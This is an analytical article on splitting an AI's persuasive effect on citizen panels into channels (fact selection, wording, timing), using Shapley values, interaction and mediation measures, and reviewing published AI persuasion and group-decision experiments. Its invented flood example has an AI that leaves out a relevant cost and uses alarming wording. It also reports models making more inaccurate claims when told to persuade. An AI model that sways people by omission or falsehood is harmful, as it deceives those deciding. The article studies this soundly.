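| Framing, selection, timing | 4 | 16 | 10 |
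| Framing, timing, selection | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| Selection, framing, timing | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Selection, timing, framing | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| Timing, framing, selection | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| Timing, selection, framing | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9.33 | 15.33 | 5.33 |
| Share of the total | 31% | 51% | 18% |

Every row adds up to 30, so the averages do too. The calculation splits each joint effect equally between the channels that produce it. Framing, for example, gets the 4 points it produces alone, half of the 8 points it produces with selection, and a third of the 4 points that need all three channels, for a total of 4 + 4 + 1.33 = 9.33.

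The case for this rule is that it follows from four requirements, or axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the Shapley value as the only division that satisfies the axioms of its theory. In Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, the list is:

- Efficiency: the channels' values add up to the total effect.
- Symmetry: two channels that would add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same value.
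- Null player: a channel that never changes support gets zero.
- Additivity: if the town calculates the values separately for two outcomes, such as votes cast by riverside residents and votes cast by everyone else, the two sets of values add up to the values for all votes.

The first three properties seem hard to reject, but without the fourth they allow more than one division. Another rule divides each joint effect in proportion to the channels' separate effects, here 4 to 8 to 2. It gives framing 7.8 points, selection 18.8 and timing 3.4. These values also add up to 30, and the rule satisfies symmetry and gives nothing to a channel that does nothing, but it fails additivity. Selection's share is 63% under this rule and 51% under the Shapley division, so a council that wants the Shapley figure has to care about additivity, a fairly technical property.

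### Does a Shapley value predict anything?

A more practical objection is that replacing the AI's wording with neutral wording never changes support by 9.33 points. The AI's wording adds 4, 12 or 16 points, depending on what else is in the briefing. A council that paid for neutral wording and expected support to fall by about 9 points would be wrong whichever briefing it started from.

*Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines the effect of a factor in a three-factor experiment as a weighted average of its effects across the four combinations of the other two factors' settings. The summaries of framing's effect described so far differ only in their weights.

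| Summary of framing's effect | Neither other change (4) | Omission only (12) | Late estimate only (4) | Both (16) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the staff's briefing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Main effect | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 9.33 |
| Removed from the AI's briefing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

The Shapley value therefore predicts the average effect of the AI's wording across a set of briefings in which a third have neither of the other two changes, a third have both, and a third have just one, split equally between the two. But there is no reason to think any real AI produces that mix.

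A better reply is that the Shapley value is meant to divide a total, not to predict the effect of a repair. Suppose three contractors had each built one part of the AI, for choosing facts, wording them or scheduling them, and the town wanted to divide responsibility for the 30 points among them. It would need shares that add up to 30 and don't depend on the order in which it considered the parts. The editor wants to know what a repair would change, and the removal effects already show that.

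The town's Shapley values are also better supported than most. Machine learning researchers use Shapley values to explain a model's prediction by its input features, and they have to decide what the model would predict if a feature were "absent". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls representing a model as a game of this kind "non-trivial", and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says this decision is often the most consequential one in the analysis. One option is to replace the absent features with reference values, which amounts to an intervention. The town did this with real briefings. It used the staff's version of any absent channel, and 30 panels received each combination. Every gain in the table of orders is therefore the effect of a change that the experiment tested, although the average of those gains is not itself the effect of any tested change.

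A Shapley value also gives equal weight to every order, and some orders may make no sense. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that Shapley values mislead about the importance of a model's features partly because they count sets of features that should be excluded. For the flood briefings, an analyst might argue that an AI must choose facts before wording them, and keep only the three orders in which selection comes before framing. Framing then gets 14.67 points (49% of the total), selection 9.33 and timing 6. Another analyst might point out that the morning wording affects which questions members ask, and so which facts the AI gives them later, and keep only the orders in which framing comes before selection. Framing then gets 4 points (13%), selection 21.33 and timing 4.67.

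*Explainability is NOT a Game* also warns that a feature that matters can get a Shapley value of zero, so that people overlook it. This could easily happen to a channel. Suppose there are only two channels, and the AI's alarming sentence lowers support when residents know the maintenance cost, perhaps because it then looks like a sales pitch. Support is 40% with the staff's briefing, 32% with the alarming sentence alone, 48% with the cost omitted and 56% with both changes. The sentence lowers support by 8 points when residents know the cost and raises it by 8 when they don't. Its main effect and its Shapley value are both zero, and selection gets all 16 points of the total effect. Yet neutral wording in the AI's briefing would lower support by 8 points. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) makes the same point about averaged effects in survey experiments.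 A precise estimate near zero implies that a factor has little effect on average, but the factor may still have a strong influence.

### An interaction measure that doesn't depend on the baseline

The town can report the joint effects separately instead of dividing them, but their sizes also depend on the starting point. For instance, the joint effect of wording and omission is 8 points with the morning estimate but 12 with the late one.

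The staff's briefing gives the town a natural baseline, but many experiments don't have one. Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, reanalysed a survey in which 547 Ugandan villagers chose between imaginary presidential candidates who differed in ethnicity, education, campaign promises and political record. The record had seven versions, such as a member of parliament who had done well, a village politician who hadn't, and a businessman. None of the seven is an obvious baseline, but the usual measure of interaction requires one, and the choice changes how combinations of traits compare.

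Egami and Imai propose the average marginal interaction effect instead. It takes the effect of a combination relative to some baseline and subtracts the main effect of each factor:

$$\pi(f,s) = \underbrace{E[Y(f,s) - Y(f_0,s_0)]}_{\text{effect of the combination}} - \underbrace{\psi_F(f,f_0)}_{\text{main effect of } f} - \underbrace{\psi_S(s,s_0)}_{\text{main effect of } s}$$

The usual measure takes the combined effect of both factors and subtracts the effect each has when the other is at its baseline. To compare the two measures, we can average the flood data over both timings. Support is then 41% with neither the AI's wording nor its omission, 45% with the wording alone, 51% with the omission alone and 65% with both.

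| Briefing | Usual measure, baseline "neither" | Usual measure, baseline "wording only" | Egami and Imai, baseline "neither" | Egami and Imai, baseline "wording only" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Wording only | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Omission only | 0 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The usual measure of interaction is automatically zero for any briefing that shares a setting with the baseline. With the first baseline, it is 10 points larger for the briefing with both changes than for the one with only the wording changed. With the second baseline, it is the same for both. On Egami and Imai's measure, the gap between these two briefings is 5 points with either baseline. Changing the baseline shifts every value in the column by the same amount, so the gap between any other pair of briefings also stays the same.

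Their measure gives zero for both changes compared with neither, even though the two clearly reinforce each other. This always happens when each factor has two settings, each used half of the time, because the main effects (here 9 and 15 points) already include the interaction and add up to the full 24-point difference. The interaction appears in the mixed briefings, where each change by itself has an effect 5 points smaller than its main effect. A reader who compared only the two extremes would wrongly conclude that the channels don't interact.

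Egami and Imai show that these measures always add up to the effect of the whole combination. For the AI's full briefing, the measures for pairs are zero, so the total effect is 29 points from the main effects plus one point from the three-way interaction.

Like a main effect, the measure depends on how often each setting occurs. If a proportion $q_F$ of the briefings have the AI's wording and, independently, a proportion $q_S$ have its omission, the interaction for both changes compared with neither is

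$$10\,(1 - q_F - q_S)$$

This is 8 points if each change occurs in one briefing in ten and −8 points if each occurs in nine in ten, although the support levels are the same. Egami and Imai acknowledge that the result depends on these frequencies and suggest using those in the population of interest, such as how often actual candidates have each attribute. They also say that averaged measures like theirs "may be of little use" to someone who wants to find the best treatment. Researchers with that aim usually estimate the effects of specific combinations, and a town choosing between repairs needs the same kind of estimate.

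All of these calculations need factors that the researcher randomized. According to *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025), adding variables from the context of a survey experiment to such interaction measures as if they were extra attributes violates the principle of random assignment. For the same reason, the town can't treat facts that panel members bring up themselves as a fourth factor, even though those facts may well interact with the AI's wording.

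### When the wording both prompts a fact and strengthens it

Suppose insurers charge less in towns with a flood barrier. The briefing doesn't mention this, but in some panels a member who knows it tells the others. That happens in 20% of panels with the staff's wording and 60% with the AI's. If nobody mentions it, average support is 40% with the staff's wording and 44% with the AI's. If someone does, the averages are 48% and 60%.

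Panels average 40 + 0.2 × 8 = 41.6% with the staff's wording and 44 + 0.6 × 16 = 53.6% with the AI's, so the total effect of the wording is 12 points. The fact mediates part of this effect and also interacts with the wording, since it adds 8 points after the staff's version and 16 after the AI's.

The *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* warns that analyzing mediation and interaction separately gives inaccurate estimates when the same variable both mediates and interacts. It recommends a four-way decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Let $\mu_{tm}$ be mean support with wording $t$ (1 for the AI's) when the fact is voiced ($m=1$) or not ($m=0$), and let $p_t$ be the chance that someone voices it with wording $t$. The interaction is $I = \mu_{11} - \mu_{10} - \mu_{01} + \mu_{00}$, which is 8 points here.

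| Component | Formula | Points | What the wording does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | $\mu_{10} - \mu_{00}$ | 4 | Raises support even if nobody voices the fact |
| Reference interaction | $I\,p_0$ | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | Strengthens the fact where it would have come up anyway |
| Mediated interaction | $I\,(p_1 - p_0)$ | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | Gets the fact voiced and also strengthens it |
| Pure indirect effect | $(\mu_{01} - \mu_{00})(p_1 - p_0)$ | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | Gets the fact voiced, with the force it has after the staff's wording |

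The components add up to 12, provided the town can estimate the effects of the fact, which requires the strong assumptions of mediation analysis.

As in the flood-story example, the indirect effect depends on which wording the analyst holds fixed. It is 3.2 points (27% of the total) with the staff's wording and 3.2 + 3.2 = 6.4 points (53%) with the AI's. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2020) shows that the difference between the two is the mediated interaction.

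Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that mediated interaction can carry important information, though they report that analysts often consider it a nuisance. In the flood example, either of two repairs would remove it. If the town stopped the wording from making the fact more common, it would remove the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect, 6.4 points in all. If it stopped the wording from making the fact more persuasive, it would remove both interactions, 4.8 points in all. A report that described the effect as "53% mediation and 40% interaction" would count the 3.2 points of mediated interaction twice.

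The town could also split the mediated interaction equally between the direct and indirect routes, which would attribute 4.8 points, or 40%, to the indirect route, through the fact. This is the Shapley value with the two routes as the players, and the same objections apply.

The four-way version needs its own reference, which in the table is "nobody voices the fact". If the reference is instead "someone always voices it", the controlled direct effect becomes 60 − 48 = 12 points, equal to the whole effect, and the reference interaction becomes −6.4. The last two components don't change. A town that publishes the first two should say which reference it used.

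Adding a second mediator increases the number of components. Gao, Li and Luo (2020), in *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators*, divide the total effect into ten components when neither mediator affects the other. When one does, two of the reference interactions can't be separated, so nine components remain. This happens in their study of alcohol and blood pressure, where body mass affects a liver enzyme. It is another consequence of the problem that Avin and colleagues identified, where a single variable would have to respond to two different values of the treatment at once.

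### Interactions that come from majority voting

Whether two channels interact can also depend on the outcome that the town measures. Suppose each of a panel's 25 members votes independently and supports the barrier with probability $p$. The panel approves the barrier if at least 13 of them vote for it:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k} p^k (1-p)^{25-k}$$

Suppose two channels each add 10 percentage points to $p$, whether or not the other is present. Their effects on the panel's decision interact, even though their effects on members' votes don't.

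| Individual support before either channel | Approval with neither | With one | With both | Interaction in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 15% | 50% | +21 points |
| 40% | 15% | 50% | 85% | 0 points |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 98% | −21 points |

In the first row, either channel alone raises the chance of approval by about 14 points, and the two together raise it by 48. This happens because, when support is far below half, ten more points rarely change the majority, but the next ten often do. An analyst who saw only the decisions might wrongly conclude that the alarming sentence makes the omission more persuasive. When support starts at 50%, the combined effect appears smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because one channel is usually enough to produce a majority.

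Real panel members influence one another, which weakens the pattern. If panels' support levels follow a bell curve with the 15-point standard deviation assumed for the factorial experiment, the chances in the first row become about 9%, 25% and 50%, and the interaction shrinks from 21 points to about 9.

Both scales are legitimate, since a council deciding whether to use the AI probably cares most about decisions, while a researcher studying persuasion cares about votes. But an interaction in decisions is weak evidence that one channel changes how members respond to another. The exception is an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect, as when the alarming sentence backfired once residents knew the cost, because no rescaling that keeps higher support above lower support can remove the reversal.

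### What the town can still report

The most useful result to publish is the average for each of the eight briefings, with the number of panels it is based on. Readers can then calculate an addition effect, a removal effect or a Shapley value, and reweight the results for an AI that behaves differently. If the town measured both support and decisions, it should publish averages for both.

For readers who want something shorter, the town could report how much each channel's contribution varies over the six orders.

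| Channel | Smallest contribution | Largest contribution | Range of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 4 points | 16 points | 13% to 53% |
| Selection | 8 points | 24 points | 27% to 80% |
| Timing | 2 points | 10 points | 7% to 33% |

These ranges come from the true averages. Ranges from real data would also include sampling error, which tends to widen them. With 30 panels per briefing, each of framing's four possible effects has a standard error of 3.9 points. Even if the channels didn't interact, the largest and smallest of the four estimates would differ by about 8 points on average, so the town should publish the test for interactions with the ranges. The Shapley value, which uses all eight briefings, has a standard error of 2.0 points.

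It can also leave the joint effects undivided. Of the 30-point difference from the staff's briefing, 14 points come from the three changes acting separately, 12 appear only when a particular pair of changes is combined, and 4 appear only when all three are. The council can then see that more than half of the AI's influence comes from combinations, which a set of three shares would hide.

The channels can be ranked even though their ranges overlap. When two are compared from the same starting briefing, selection always adds more than framing, and framing more than timing. For instance, the omission gives 48% and the alarming wording 44% with the morning estimate, compared with 54% and 46% with the late one. An experiment with 240 panels might not establish the whole ranking, since framing adds only 2 percentage points more than timing when each is the only change, and 6 more when the cost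 is also missing.

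## What do persuasion experiments show about facts and wording?

In the invented flood data, the omission always added more support than the alarming wording did. Several large experiments offer real evidence on how much of an AI's persuasiveness comes from its facts and how much from the way it presents them. They all test one person with one AI, so they can show how an AI affects a resident who hasn't yet talked to anyone else, but not what happens once other residents can supply a missing fact or dispute a false one.

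### Eight instructions for a persuader

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults in three experiments. In the main conditions, people discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a stance on that issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

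The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The information instruction was to focus on facts and evidence.

The information instruction moved opinion the most, by 10.60 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.34 points for the basic instruction. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic one.

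GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. In a validation sample, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by 0.30 points per extra claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

### What does the 44% measure?

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all their conditions, and 75% for models trained only by their developers. The 44% describes variation across conditions, not the share of the persuasive effect that comes from facts.

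The estimate comes from a two-stage regression. First, a machine-learning model predicts the average number of claims in each condition from what the researchers assigned, such as the language model and its instruction. Then a linear regression predicts people's final opinions from that predicted number, their initial opinions and the experiment they took part in. The regression uses the predicted number instead of the actual one because someone who is curious about politics may ask more questions, get more claims in reply and also be easier to persuade.

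The researchers compare how well three regressions fit. One leaves out the number of claims, one includes it, and one also includes the best available prediction of each condition's persuasive effect. The share explained is then

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{claims}} - R^2_{\text{without}}}{R^2_{\text{best}} - R^2_{\text{without}}}$$

where $R^2$ is the proportion of the variation in opinions that a regression explains.

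This fraction measures only differences between conditions. If every condition had produced exactly ten claims per conversation, the number of claims would explain 0% of the variability, even if those claims accounted for all of the persuasion. Measuring a channel share would require comparing the AI's effect with and without the claims.

A rough calculation shows how different the two figures can be. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved opinion by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the claims would account for 1.7 points, or 18% of the effect. This estimate of the channel share is also unreliable, because it assumes that the first claim in a conversation adds no more than the twentieth.

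### The exclusion restriction

The claims may not have caused the differences between conditions, because the researchers randomized the instructions rather than the number of claims the models made. Estimating the effect of a claim from the effect of an instruction requires the exclusion restriction, which here means that the instruction affects opinion only by changing the number of claims.

Let $z$ be the instruction, $C$ the number of claims that the AI makes, and $Y_i(z,c)$ the opinion that person $i$ would hold after instruction $z$ and $c$ claims. The restriction is

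$$Y_i(z,c) = Y_i(z',c) \quad \text{for every } z,\ z' \text{ and } c$$

If it holds, and every extra claim has the same effect, then comparing two instructions gives

$$\text{effect of one claim} = \frac{E[Y \mid z=1] - E[Y \mid z=0]}{E[C \mid z=1] - E[C \mid z=0]}$$

Suppose the flood town tells its AI to use more facts. The number of claims rises from 10 to 20 and support for the barrier rises by 3 points, so the formula gives 0.3 points per claim. But if the instruction also makes the AI sound more certain, and that accounts for 1 of the 3 points, each added claim raises support by only 0.2 points, even though the formula still gives 0.3.

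Mediation analysis allows the instruction to affect opinion directly, but assumes that no hidden causes affect both claims and opinion. The exclusion restriction allows such hidden causes but rules out a direct effect. An analyst who accepts the restriction has therefore assumed that claims explain the whole difference between two instructions, and can't use it to estimate what share they explain.

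The 44% figure is a reason to doubt the restriction. If only claims mattered, and each had the same effect, their number should explain nearly all of the variability between conditions. The shortfall could partly reflect errors in the first-stage predictions, or claims being more persuasive when a better model makes them. But the instructions clearly changed more than the number of claims. With the information instruction, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

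Hackenburg and colleagues say the regression measures the strength of an association, and measuring an association doesn't require the restriction. But they also make a causal claim when they call information a "key mechanism driving these persuasion gains".

### Did the false claims help?

With the information instruction, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 without it. Given the accuracy figures, that is roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims, up from at most 8 and 2. The increase in either kind of claim could have made the model more persuasive.

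In one experiment, researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary information instruction, and its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, though the difference in persuasion wasn't statistically significant. In a separate analysis of all the conditions, the researchers controlled for the total number of claims and found no significant positive association between inaccurate claims and persuasion.

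These results suggest that the false claims were a by-product, but the fabrication test was weak because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval for the change in persuasion of about −1.7 to +0.3 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 16 points, more than six times the change caused by the instruction. If the effect on persuasion grows in proportion to the change in accuracy, false claims could still have added up to 1.8 points to GPT-4o's persuasiveness.

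### Taking the facts away

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of facts more directly in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before national elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned some people to talk to an AI that had to avoid facts. The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants, and its AI supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. The Polish experiment had 2,118 participants, and its AI supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. It also tested a non-personalized version of the AI and a non-specific one.

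The table shows how far people moved towards the AI's candidate, on a scale from 0 (prefers one candidate) to 100 (prefers the other).

| The AI's candidate | Usual version | No-facts version |
|---|---|---|
| Carney | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Poilievre | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Trzaskowski | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Nawrocki | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Another way to measure persuasion is the difference in final preference between people who talked to AIs on opposite sides. In Poland, this difference was 9.9 points with the usual version of the AI. Removing facts reduced it by 7.7 points (95% interval 3.7 to 11.8), or 78%. Removing personalization reduced it by only 1.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

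The effect of removing facts on voting intentions is less clear. The share of people who said they would vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points with the usual pro-Poilievre AI and by 2.5 points with the no-facts version. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions for Carney or for either candidate in the first round in Poland.

In Poland, the pro-Nawrocki AI without facts moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since people who first give an extreme rating often give a milder one next time. Comparisons between randomly assigned versions of the AI don't have this problem.

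The 78% can't be attributed to facts alone, because the no-facts version also had to avoid evidence and reason-based strategies. This ruled out even arguments with no checkable fact in them, such as "a president should be able to work with people who disagree with him". The 78% also includes anything that facts and wording achieve only in combination, because it measures the persuasion lost through removal.

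Even so, these arms are better evidence than a record of which strategies the AI used. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee objected that such a record is only correlational and asked for an experiment that randomized the strategies. The manuscript under review was an earlier version of the paper, and its summary in the file covers only American experiments.

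*Just the facts*, a study of why talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, randomly assigned 1,297 people to conditions that included eight kinds of dialogue with GPT-4. The dialogues still reduced belief when the AI was concise, when people knew it was meant to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

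That null result doesn't rule out a small effect, because there were only roughly 160 people per kind of dialogue. The paper also reports that reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator of the change in belief. That finding depends on the assumptions of mediation analysis, unlike the comparison between versions, which relies only on random assignment.

Both experiments removed facts that supported the AI's case, while the flood AI left out a fact that counted against its case, the maintenance cost. The flood AI could still make the rest of its argument, whereas a persuader without supporting facts has little to say. The large effects of removing supporting facts are therefore a poor guide to the effect of an omission like the flood AI's.

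### Limiting the AI to human speed

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then randomly assigned some people to an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This limit reduced the amount of information from about 37 claims per conversation to 12, and the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5).

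Besides changing the number of claims, the limits affected how people experienced the conversation. People rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points on 100-point scales. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 to 7 points, and found the AI more human-like. Any of these changes, or the slower replies, could have affected their opinions.

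Comparing different methods of changing the number of claims can help show whether that number is what matters. If the exclusion restriction held and every claim had the same effect, each method would give the same number of points per claim. Besides the instructions and the limits, the two Hackenburg studies include two other methods. In 2025, the researchers used a second AI model, called a reward model, to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. In 2026, they coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

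| What changed | Claims per conversation | Persuasion | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI (2025) | Varied | Varied | 0.30 |
| Reward model, open-source models (2025) | +1.15 | +2.32 | 2.0 |
| Limits on length and speed (2026) | −25 | −4.2 | 0.17 |
| Coaching for debaters (2026) | +1.6 | +1.0 (not significant) | 0.6 |

The figures in the last column range from 0.17 to 2.0. Diminishing returns could explain why a claim counts for less in a conversation that already has dozens. They explain the reward model's result less convincingly, since it added barely one claim but more than 2 points. The reward model may have picked replies with better arguments or more appealing wording. The coaching result is too imprecise to help. At 0.30 points each, its 1.6 extra claims would add only about 0.5 points, and its 95% interval of −0.5 to 2.5 points includes both that value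 and zero.

Comparing the coached debaters with the limited AI also casts doubt on the idea that persuasion depends only on the number of claims. The two were equally persuasive, but they made different numbers of claims. The coaching figures imply that the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to 4.6, so the limited AI made over seven more. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been about 2.2 points more persuasive, and the 95% interval for the difference, −1.7 to 1.6 points, excludes a lead that large. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better claims.

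Hackenburg and colleagues put more weight on the pattern across all 13 human and AI conditions. The average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was not statistically significant.

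The researchers say that their data can't explain why more claims go with more persuasion. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. The flood town would need to know which explanation is right, because correcting one false claim would hardly change the vote if residents respond to the length of the list, while removing a single argument could matter a great deal if it accounts for most of the effect.

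### Where is the evidence for wording?

None of these experiments gave people the same facts in different words. The eight instructions come closest to a test of style, but they also changed the facts. Suppose an instruction to tell stories leads the AI to make five fewer claims, and each claim adds 0.30 points. Losing those claims would make the AI 1.5 points less persuasive. If it is still as persuasive as before, the stories have added 1.5 points, but a simple comparison would show no effect of style. Moral appeals may have had weak results partly because the AI gave fewer facts when it used them.

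One feature of wording is how confident it sounds. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, an earlier study found that an AI's advantage over paid human persuaders came partly from its use of maximizers, words such as "completely". In their own data, the AI used fewer maximizers and fewer boosters ("definitely") than people did, but also fewer hedges ("perhaps"). Adjusting for all three didn't reduce its advantage. Confident language is therefore unlikely to explain why the AI was more persuasive than people, but this result doesn't show whether making the same AI sound more confident would change how persuasive it is.

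*Just the facts* provides some indirect evidence that a persuasive style wasn't essential, because the AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when it informed people without otherwise trying to persuade them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports no evidence that the AI became less persuasive when it sounded more human or when people were led to think it was an expert. However, in both studies the AI could choose different facts for different conditions.

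People's beliefs about an AI can affect how well it persuades them, even when its instructions stay the same. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. This effect comes from the source's reputation, so an editor can't fix it by rewording a sentence.

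Tailoring a message to its reader changes its wording and its facts at the same time. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization moved opinion by an extra 0.43 points, and interaction had a far larger effect. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more than that.

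The disease problem is still a clear case of a large wording effect, but choices between a sure outcome and a gamble may be unusually sensitive to wording. To test the effect of wording in AI conversations, researchers could give the AI a fixed list of facts, require it to use each one, and randomize only the style. They could also randomize the length of the list independently of style, to measure the effect of each and see whether a confident style makes extra facts more persuasive.

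### From one person to a panel of 25

Experiments with individuals probably overstate how much an AI could sway a panel by omitting a fact, because someone on the panel may already know it. Suppose one resident in ten knows the barrier's maintenance cost. A person who talks to the AI alone has a 90% chance of not knowing it, but a randomly chosen panel of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one person who does. If only one resident in a hundred knows, that chance falls to 22%. Even when someone on the panel knows the cost, it can affect the decision only if that person mentions it and the others listen.

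Similarly, in the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. On a panel of 25, one engineer might notice a false claim that the other 24 members miss. Alarming wording is harder for another member to correct, because it can affect people without telling them anything new, and nothing in "300 would flood" is false. So if facts persuade more than wording in one-to-one conversations, the same might not be true after a day of group discussion.

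If all 25 residents read the same briefing, they start with the same facts, and the 200-word message is the closer comparison. If each chats with the AI separately, they may arrive with 25 different sets of claims. The group could then pool far more information than any one member received, or mostly repeat the few claims that everyone heard.

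## What do group experiments show about timing and shared facts?

When residents arrive with different facts about the flood barrier, the panel can use all of those facts only if its members share them. Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Researchers divide the facts among group members so that the group can identify the best option by combining them, but most or all members would choose wrongly from their own facts alone.

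In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to choose between three candidates for a university post. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw the same four ratings of each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others didn't.

| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
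|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The whole group | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Before the discussion, each member has reason to prefer a different candidate. Sharing only some of the facts can weaken support for A. If member 2 mentions B's two private strengths and nobody adds anything else, member 1 counts three exceptional ratings each for A and B, so no one has a clear reason to choose A. Groups also tend to spend their time on facts that everyone already knows.

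### The same three facts, earlier or later

Yan and Gurkan (2023), in *It depends on the timing*, ran the experiment closest to a pure test of timing. People in 47 teams of four ranked five new energy drinks by likely profit during a 15-minute video call. Each member had 14 of the 25 relevant facts. A chatbot sent every team the same three critical facts, in the same words and order, two minutes apart. It started either at the beginning of the call or halfway through. The researchers controlled the chatbot, so its wording and facts couldn't vary with the conversation.

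Teams scored an average of 8.24 out of 12 with the early facts and 6.54 with the late ones. The paper's F statistic of 38.06 doesn't match its p-value of .01, but the means and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 3.2 points for the difference. The effect is probably real but could be small.

The early start also gave teams longer to discuss the facts and brought the chatbot into the conversation before members had settled into a way of working, so the 1.7 points combine several effects of timing. Because every team got the chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the late facts helped less than the early ones or didn't help at all.

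Yan and Gurkan also varied how much information members had in common. Early delivery added 2.3 points when pairs of members had identical information and 1.5 when all four had different information. The interaction wasn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +3.6 points, so 47 teams were too few to rule out a large interaction.

An early chatbot may set an example that members copy by sharing their own facts. A word-counting program gave teams with an early chatbot a higher score for analytical language in the first half of the call, 30.3 against 22.6. They also rated their teammates' information as more valuable, 4.2 against 3.8 out of 5. These differences alone don't show that better discussion produced the better rankings. Neither measure counts the facts that members shared, and the early teams may have sounded more analytical because the chatbot had given them three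 more facts to analyse.

### When early advice makes decisions worse

A chatbot that recommends an answer may affect the discussion differently from one that supplies a fact. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions. Teams that received an algorithm's advice early adopted it more readily and made better decisions, but they put less effort into working out together which factors predicted the outcome and why. The second experiment also varied the algorithm's quality, and early advice from a poor algorithm reduced performance.

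As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose teams with early advice follow it 80% of the time and are right in 50% of the cases where they ignore it. Teams with late advice follow it only 40% of the time, but because they have reasoned more, they are right in 60% of the cases where they ignore it.

| Advice is right | Correct decisions with early advice | Correct decisions with late advice | Effect of early advice |
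|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 82% | 72% | +10 points |
| 40% of the time | 42% | 52% | −10 points |

If an experiment used good and bad advice equally often, the main effect of timing would be zero. A town deciding when its AI should speak would therefore need to know how reliable the AI is.

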